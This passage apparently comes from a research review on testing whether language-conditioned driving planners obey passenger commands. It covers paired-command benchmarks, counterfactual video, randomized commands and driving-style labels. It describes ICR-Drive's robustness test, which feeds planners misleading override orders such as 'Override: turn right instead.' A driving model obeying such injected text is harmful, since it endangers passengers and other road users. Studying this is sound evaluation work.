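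A related comparison uses the alternative paths that experts had rated for WOD-E2E. You et al. found 441 pairs of these paths that they could describe with two different commands. The paths in a pair lie 3.962 meters apart on average. When the four planners received the two commands, their predictions differed by only 0.178 to 0.355 meters, or 4 to 9 percent of that distance. For each planner, both predictions were clearly closer to the requested path than to the other in at most six pairs. Nobody drove the alternative paths, so the comparison relies on the experts' view that they were reasonable.

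In the nuScenes test, which has 60 pairs of commands, a planner can carry out some commands without using them. In 43 pairs, the car is traveling at about 20 to 23 km/h and the commands are to drive at roughly 15 or 30 km/h, so a planner that holds its speed fails both. In the other 17 pairs, one command is to keep the lane and the other is to change lanes. A planner that always held its lane and speed would carry out 17 of the 120 commands, or 14.2 percent. Three of the four planners scored between 13.3 and 16.7 percent, and the fourth scored 7.5 percent. Only OpenDriveVLA carried out both commands in any pair, and it did so in two of the 60.

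None of the five planners completed any of the 38 pairs in the NAVSIM test, and two of them, Qwen-Drive and ReCogDrive, failed every command. For these two, You and colleagues fixed the separate navigation input to a neutral or straight-ahead setting so that only the sentence changed. This may have made the sentence less effective. Qwen-Drive follows labels much better than sentences, so a constant "straight" could outweigh a request to change lanes.

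### Rewritten and conflicting commands

A second simulated drive is less informative when it isn't scored against the new command. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) replays the same CARLA routes with the same seeds and changes only the navigation text. Each instruction gets eight new versions of four kinds: paraphrases, vague versions such as "Make a turn up ahead", versions with typing errors or odd capitals, and misleading orders. On a route that turns left, a misleading order might read "Override: turn right instead."

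The table gives the average driving score, out of 100, for the two planners tested. The score combines the distance completed along the original route with penalties for infractions.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full benchmark | BEVDriver, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 70.20 | 35.63 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrased | 55.46 | 61.22 | 40.75 | 43.31 |
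| Vague | 55.22 | 60.44 | 28.54 | 31.25 |
| With errors | 56.03 | 69.67 | 45.07 | 42.78 |
| Misleading | 36.76 | 37.70 | 31.24 | 34.65 |

Misleading orders lowered both planners' scores by more than 30 points on the short routes, so the text evidently influences their driving. But a planner would lose points whether it obeyed the order and turned right, leaving the route, or simply got stuck. The score therefore measures whether the text affects the driving, not whether the planner obeys it. Paraphrasing alone lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points, which suggests that unfamiliar wording also causes part of its 34-point loss under misleading orders.

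On the full benchmark, LMDrive scored 9 points higher when the instructions contained typing errors than with the original text. Typing errors are unlikely to make an instruction clearer, so differences of several points may come from chance events on a few routes.

Hamid and colleagues treat a misleading order as an attempt to override the navigation, which a good planner should resist. But a passenger who says "ignore the navigation and turn right" may have changed her mind. To score that case, a researcher has to decide who may change the route and then check whether the planner makes the corresponding maneuver.

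You et al. do specify the right response in six additional cases where obeying would be unsafe, illegal or impossible, such as parking in an occupied space. The six planners succeeded in 3 of 36 runs, each time by refusing the command. None succeeded in the 24 runs that called for a safe substitute or a limited version of the request.

### Paths added to one scene

Action Dreaming, which Renz and colleagues introduced with SimLingo in 2025, gives a planner several commands in the same simulated scene. According to You and colleagues, it checks whether each predicted path shows the commanded behavior. It therefore tests compliance and not just sensitivity. However, the planner does not drive the paths it predicts, and the test does not require it to succeed on both of two opposed commands.

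SimLingo also trained on this kind of data, and it completed three of the five pairs that any main planner completed in CARLA and the reconstructed scenes. This is weak evidence that a planner learns to use commands when its training data gives several for the same scene, because five pairs are very few and SimLingo was also the best driver in CARLA. A direct test would compare SimLingo with a copy trained without the alternatives, as Glossop and colleagues did for the robots in CAST.

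Other projects add alternatives to recorded traffic. *VeriDrive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) generates paths that the car could have taken, using typical motions and the lanes on the map. A program then checks whether each path would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or enter a lane controlled by a red light. For a collision, it records which road user the car would have hit. The results become part of a written training example, along with a description of the scene and the recorded path.

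The checks make the claims in the text traceable. If an example mentions a cyclist, the position it gives must be within one meter of a cyclist in the scene's annotations. If it says that a path leads to a collision, that must match the program's result. Zhang and colleagues note that passing these checks does not show that an explanation gives the real reasons for an action.

The other road users repeat their recorded movements, as in the NAVSIM checks described earlier. The program may therefore report a collision with a van whose driver would have braked.

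VeriDrive's alternatives also have a different purpose from the second drive in a paired test. The training text has to revise each alternative back to the expert driver's maneuver, and the planner still learns to produce the recorded path. At the left-turn intersection, VeriDrive would teach a planner to judge the option of going straight, but not to go straight when a passenger asks.

The reported improvements are therefore in driving quality. On nuScenes, the full version of VeriDrive and OmniDrive, the system it builds on, both have an average path error of 0.33 meters. VeriDrive's predicted collision rate is 0.24 percent, compared with 0.30 percent for OmniDrive, and the rate at which its paths leave the drivable area is 2.03 percent, compared with 3.00 percent. These scores show that checked alternatives can help a planner avoid mistakes, but they were measured without changing a command.

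### Generated video against a second simulated run

Added paths lack the camera view along the way. The world-model study by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, measures how well generated video can supply it. Each of its 186 cases has three runs in CARLA:

1. The test car follows its original motion while an event occurs, such as a car emerging from a side street.
2. The test car accelerates, brakes or stops, and the same event occurs.
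3. The test car moves as in run 2, but the event never happens.

The runs share their first 1.5 seconds. A world model then has to generate the next second of run 2. If *P* is the true video from run 2, *U* is the video from run 3 and *Ŷ* is the generated one, the score is

$$\mathrm{Rec}(\hat{Y}) = \frac{\Delta(\hat{Y})-\Delta(U)}{\Delta(P)-\Delta(U)}$$

where Δ is a video's similarity to *P* minus its similarity to *U*. A score of 1 means that the generated video matches the true one on this measure, 0 means that it matches the run without the event, and 0.5 means that it is equally close to both.

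Given only the shared opening and the new motion, the models Vista and DrivingWorld scored 0.38 and 0.31. Zhang and colleagues then added evidence from the rest of the original recording. Their method estimates the distance to each visible surface, shifts the recorded pixels to where they would appear from the new camera position, and has the world model fill in the rest. This raised Vista's score to 0.70 and DrivingWorld's to 0.67.

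The score mainly detects whether an event of the right kind occurs, so it needs a second measure beside it. In a control experiment, pixels from a different recording of a similar event scored 0.62 and 0.64, close to the 0.66 and 0.67 for pixels from the correct recording. But the images produced from the different recording were more than twice as far from the true ones on a measure of visual difference.

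Like VeriDrive, the method assumes that other road users do not react to the car's new motion. This is true in the benchmark, where they follow a script. Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable in real traffic for about a second, since people take roughly that long to respond. Over a longer period, a pedestrian who would have stopped for the car keeps walking in the generated video.

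The study also changes only the car's speed, not its route. A car that goes straight on instead of turning left soon faces a street that the original recording may never have shown. The method then has fewer pixels to shift, and more of the view has to be generated from what the model learned in training. Crossing the junction also takes longer than a second, so the other drivers would have time to react.

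### Random commands to a human driver

On a real road, a researcher cannot reset the traffic, but she can choose the command at random. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer did this with a human driver. After the car cleared each intersection, a synthetic voice announced a randomly selected legal maneuver for the next one. Left, right, and straight were all legal in 145 of the 321 encounters. Only left and right were legal in 67, right and straight in 58, and left and straight in 51.

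Random selection breaks the link between the command and the driver's own plans. Take the 145 encounters with three options. If each option was equally likely, about 48 received each command. The encounters with "turn left" and those with "go straight" should then have similar traffic, signals and driver preferences on average, apart from chance differences. Comparing the two groups estimates the average effect of the command on turning left:

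$$P(A=\text{left}\mid \mathrm{do}(L=\text{left})) - P(A=\text{left}\mid \mathrm{do}(L=\text{straight}))$$

If the driver turned left in 47 of 48 encounters after "turn left" and in 1 of 48 after "go straight" (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 46/48, or about 96 percentage points.

The comparison has to stay within intersections that offer the same options. The voice could not announce a left turn at the 58 encounters that allowed only right or straight, so pooling all 321 encounters would mix the effect of the command with differences between the roads.

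It also has to include encounters in which the driver missed the turn or did something else. Keeping only the drives that matched their commands would guarantee perfect agreement, much as having an annotator write the commands afterward does. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer used the encounters to test planners but did not report an estimate of the driver's compliance.

Even if commands are selected at random, two assumptions remain. An earlier command must not change how the driver responds to the current one, for instance by leaving him in an awkward lane or making him expect another sudden turn. The announcement must also mean the same thing each time, which is doubtful if he sometimes hears it too late. Any estimate would describe driving only in the city where the researchers collected the data.

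Random commands would also be valuable for training, because the scene before the announcement does not reveal them. If the options are equally likely and the driver obeys, the command adds 1 bit of information when there are two options and about 1.58 bits when there are three, or 1.26 bits on average over the 321 encounters. Hindsight commands added 0.1 bits in the earlier example of 100 approaches, where the maneuver was usually clear from the scene. The advantage of random commands shrinks once the driver starts to respond.

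Each encounter still yields only one drive. The driver left one legal maneuver untried in each of the 176 encounters with two options and two in each of the 145 with three, so 466 alternatives have no recording. Random selection lets a researcher estimate what the driver would do on average after "go straight on", but not what he would have done at the particular intersection where the voice told him to turn left.

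## Commands about manner, such as "drive more gently"

The commands discussed so far mostly tell a car where to go, but a passenger may also tell it how to drive, as in "drive more gently". An observer can check "turn left" against a single path, but "more gently" means more gently than the car would otherwise have driven, and a single path doesn't show that.

Checking "drive more gently" requires a second drive for comparison, but some commands about speed do not. "Drive at 30 km/h" sets a fixed standard, as do the paired speed bands that You and colleagues used. "Slow down" compares the car's speed with its speed a moment earlier, and a recording contains both.

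### A stop from 50 km/h

Suppose a recorded car brakes for a red light from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a peak deceleration of 2 m/s². If it brakes at that rate throughout, it stops in 6.9 seconds and 48 meters. A reader would need more facts than these to judge whether the stop was gentle.

| What else is known | What the peak of 2 m/s² means |
|---|---|
| This driver usually peaks at 3 m/s² on this approach | The stop was gentler than usual |
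| This driver usually peaks at 2 m/s² here | The stop was ordinary |
| The red light was visible from 150 m, and nearly everyone brakes softly here | The long clear view explains the soft braking |
| The light turned red when the car was 48 m away | No gentler stop was possible |

An annotator who watches this stop and writes "brake gently" is comparing it with other stops, by other drivers in other traffic. To tell whether the driver braked more gently on request, we would need to see the same driver make the same approach in the same traffic without the request. If his deceleration would have peaked at 3 m/s² in that case, he met the request, but if it would have peaked at 1.5, he braked harder than usual for those conditions.

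Let *b*(*S*, ℓ) be the peak braking in scene *S* under command ℓ. The driver complies with "more gently" if

$$b(S, \text{gentler}) < b(S, \text{neutral})$$

A log shows at most one of two values: how hard the driver brakes with the command, or how hard the driver brakes without it. When the command is written after the drive, the log shows braking without the command, because nobody had asked the driver for anything. An annotator who labels the recording "brake more gently" therefore attaches the command to the drive it was supposed to change.

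### Missing speed and style commands in doScenes

Roy and colleagues say doScenes lacks speed and style commands mainly because its commands were written after the drives. They warn that planners trained on the dataset may not respond to prompts about speed or style, and suggest that future datasets include such instructions to produce particular driving responses.

Their explanation is plausible, because the taxi test calls for an instruction only when the car departs from its default behavior. An annotator can easily imagine the default at an intersection, such as continuing straight. For braking, the default is how the driver usually brakes, which an annotator cannot learn from a short clip of a stranger.

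### Style labels from recorded motion

Other projects label style directly. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labeled nearly 30,000 recorded driving scenes "aggressive", "normal" or "conservative". They sorted the scenes into eleven types, such as lane following and crosswalks, and derived thresholds for each style from how drivers' speed and acceleration varied within each type. A vision-language model then also labeled the scenes, using the video and the car's motion.

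If either method chose "aggressive", that became the label. "Conservative" required both to agree, and everything else was "normal". People reviewed difficult cases.

The stop from 50 km/h would get its label from how other people drove in similar scenes. The grouping removes some differences in circumstances. For lane following, it separates scenes by whether the road curves and whether the car ahead is close, far away or absent. The cruder crosswalk rule counts a car as conservative if its average speed is very low, for example below 2 m/s, and as aggressive if it is steadily accelerating. A car crawling in a queue could therefore count as conservative, and a car pulling away after a pedestrian has crossed could count as aggressive.

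Hao and colleagues then gave these labels to planners. One planner, DiffusionDrive, produced plans that averaged 1.001 meters from the human path with the label and 1.167 meters without it. But the label came from the recorded drive, so it is a hint about how fast that driver went, like the matched commands in the ADE comparisons.

Their main score also depends on the log. It compares the distance that the planner covers in four seconds with the distance that the human driver covered:

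$$S_{\mathrm{EP}} = \max\left(1 - 1.2\left(\frac{d_{\text{planner}} - d_{\text{human}}}{r}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

Here *r* is a tolerance between 3 and 7 meters that depends on how far the human drove. Suppose an aggressive driver covered 40 meters, so *r* is 7, and a researcher changes the label to "conservative". A planner that responds by covering 34 meters scores 0.12 on this part, while one that ignores the label and covers 40 meters scores 1.

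Other parts of the score use fixed limits, although "more gently" is a comparison. The limits on acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) are 20 percent stricter for conservative driving and 20 percent looser for aggressive driving. A planner that always brakes very softly can meet all three sets of limits without responding to the label.

One experiment changes the label on the same scenes by running DiffusionDrive with the same label for every scene, whatever the recorded style.

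| Label given to DiffusionDrive | Score for avoiding predicted collisions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None (version without style input) | 90.63 | 79.33 |
| Label from the recording | 92.81 | 84.10 |
| Always aggressive | 92.01 | 83.04 |
| Always normal | 92.16 | 83.52 |
| Always conservative | 94.98 | 83.90 |

The planner, which learned from labels written after the drives, responded sensibly to the label "conservative" by keeping a larger safety margin. The experiment doesn't show whether its braking became gentler, because Hao and colleagues did not report peak braking or jerk for each label.

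With fixed labels, the planner kept 78 to 96 percent of its 4.77-point improvement over the version without style input, so most of the improvement did not depend on giving it the right label for the scene. The paper takes the lower overall scores with fixed labels as evidence that the recorded labels are reliable.

### Styles that belong to a driver

A dataset can also assign a style to a person. Each driver in *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (2024) rated their own style on a questionnaire, and an expert rated it too. A driver rated as cautious keeps that label even on a day when she is late and brakes hard.

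For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people driving the same 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They trained a model to match each driver's questionnaire answers to that person's driving, and a planner called DMW then used the result to imitate the driver's style. Because everyone drove the same scenarios, differences in driving are easier to attribute to the drivers than in StyleDrive.

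The recordings also include the speed that PDM-Lite, an expert driving program, would have chosen at each moment. If PDM-Lite would pass a row of parked cars at 40 km/h and the driver passes at 32, the 8 km/h difference is a sign of caution. This baseline comes from the same scene, but it reflects the program's driving, not the driver's own. Neither comparison shows how a driver would respond if a passenger asked for a gentler ride.

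### Requests made before the drive

Wang and colleagues also gave DMW style instructions before it drove. They wrote nine for each scenario, covering three styles at three levels of directness. An indirect instruction might say that the passenger is in a hurry without mentioning speed. For each instruction, a language model proposed a preferred speed, a safety margin, and limits on acceleration and steering, and experts reviewed these values. DMW learned to meet them by trial and error, so its training did not require a recording of someone driving gently on request.

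The researchers tested DMW and SimLingo on Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop routes in CARLA, and changed the style instruction.

| Measure | SimLingo, neutral → conservative | DMW, neutral → conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration | 5.22 → 5.29 m/s² | 5.43 → 5.26 m/s² |
| Comfort score | 24.67 → 26.99 | 28.67 → 34.62 |
| Distance to the car ahead | 27.81 → 29.12 m | 27.60 → 30.05 m |
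| Travel time | 31.41 → 33.02 s | 40.75 → 47.38 s |
| Routes completed successfully | 65.85% → 65.56% | 70.95% → 71.56% |

DMW's average acceleration fell by only 3 percent, but its comfort score rose by 6 points. It took 16 percent longer and completed about as many routes as before. Wang and colleagues ended each route at the first collision, so the averages may cover different stretches of road. A fairer comparison would use only routes that the planner completed under both instructions.

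In another test, they ran DMW with the profiles of four drivers, with and without a conservative instruction. The table shows DMW's average acceleration in scenarios with traffic signs.

| Driver profile | No instruction | Conservative instruction |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 7.12 m/s² | 6.37 m/s² |
| D2 | 5.72 m/s² | 5.51 m/s² |
| D3 | 5.96 m/s² | 5.91 m/s² |
| D4 | 6.54 m/s² | 5.81 m/s² |

With D1's profile, the planner drove more gently when asked, but still accelerated harder than with D2's or D3's profile and no instruction. An annotator who used the same threshold for every driver, say 6 m/s², would label D1's obedient drive harsh and D2's ordinary drive gentle. Only the comparison within each row shows whether the planner responded to the request.

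Acceleration also fell for all four profiles in merging scenarios, by 0.10 to 0.47 m/s². Some of these changes are too small to mean much alone, since a neutral instruction in overtaking scenarios changed the average by 0.09 to 0.29 m/s², upward for two profiles and downward for two. Acceleration changed in the requested direction in all eight conservative comparisons, which is better evidence, although each scenario type had only three test routes.

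Five evaluators also rated video clips, knowing which style the planner had been asked for. For conservative driving in emergency-braking scenarios, they gave SimLingo an average of 6.9 out of 10 and DMW 8.4. SimLingo's fairly high rating doesn't show that it responded to the instruction, because a planner that always drives smoothly could get the same one. Evaluators could instead watch two clips of the same scene without knowing the commands and pick the gentler one.

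### The same drivers on the same roads

Data from real roads allow a weaker version of this comparison. *Need data for driver behaviour analysis?* (Romera, Bergasa and Arroyo, 2016) introduced UAH-DriveSet, in which six people drove fixed routes while acting out normal, drowsy and aggressive driving. One route was 25 kilometers of motorway and the other was 16 kilometers of secondary road. The request came before the drive, and each person's normal run provides a baseline for their aggressive one.

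The baseline is imperfect because the researchers could not repeat the traffic. A driver may meet a slow truck on the normal run and an empty road on the aggressive one. Lights, weather and the driver's familiarity with the route can also change. Six drivers, two roads and three styles make 36 combinations, so the dataset's roughly 500 minutes average about 14 minutes per combination, or roughly one run. One traffic jam could noticeably affect the difference between two styles.

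*Driver Behaviour Soft-Sensor based on Neurofuzzy Systems and Weighted Projection* (Escaño, Ridao-Olivar and colleagues, 2025) also lists a different car for each participant, from a small Kia to an Audi Q5. Comparing runs by the same person avoids this difference. The participants were acting, so they may have exaggerated. Nobody asked them to drive gently, so the closest comparison is between aggressive and normal driving.

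Escaño and colleagues tried to recover the requested style from the recorded motion. The best of the standard classifiers they tested was right 63.9 percent of the time with the speed limit as an input, and 53.8 percent without it. Guessing among three equally common styles would be right about 33 percent of the time. Motion therefore gives some indication of the requested style, but an annotator who relies on it would often name a different one.

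Repeating each route many times and choosing the style at random before each run would, on average, even out differences in traffic between the styles. Random commands do the same for a human driver's turns.

### Testing a request for gentler driving

A researcher can compare a planner's drives directly with a paired test like that of You and colleagues, giving the planner a neutral command such as "drive as usual" in one run and "drive more gently" in the other. A neutral command is a better baseline than no text because some planners change their path when they receive any sentence at all.

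She also has to choose a measure beforehand. For the stop from 50 km/h, it could be peak braking:

$$b(S, \text{neutral}) - b(S, \text{gentler}) > \delta$$

The margin *δ* should exceed the variation between neutral runs with different seeds. If those runs peak between 2.8 and 3.1 m/s², a peak of 2.7 m/s² after a command to drive more gently is weak evidence of a response, while a peak of 2 m/s² is a clear response. Jerk may also matter. A car that reaches 2 m/s² of braking in 0.2 seconds has an average jerk of 10 m/s³ and may jolt passengers, but taking one second reduces the jerk to 2 m/s³.

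A car can brake less by never setting off or by rolling through the red light. In both runs, the car must therefore stop before the line, avoid collisions and finish the trip within a stated time. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar order, measuring how closely a planner's motion matches a human style only after checks on safety and the driving task.

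The scene must leave room for a gentler stop. If the command comes 60 meters before the stop line, constant braking at 1.6 m/s² is enough, so a planner that normally peaks at 3 m/s² can improve. If it comes at 32 meters, the planner needs 3 m/s² and cannot stop more gently. A planner that already brakes as softly as the scene allows would also show no improvement, and the researcher should exclude that scene rather than count it as disobedience. Adding a request to drive more briskly, where it is safe, would show whether the planner can drive both more gently and more briskly than usual.

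Recorded frames are less suitable for this test. The stop at 2 m/s² takes 6.9 seconds, which is longer than any planner in the frozen-intersection test predicts, so a plan can show soft braking even if the car would have to brake hard after the plan ends. In closed loop, the researcher can measure the whole stop.
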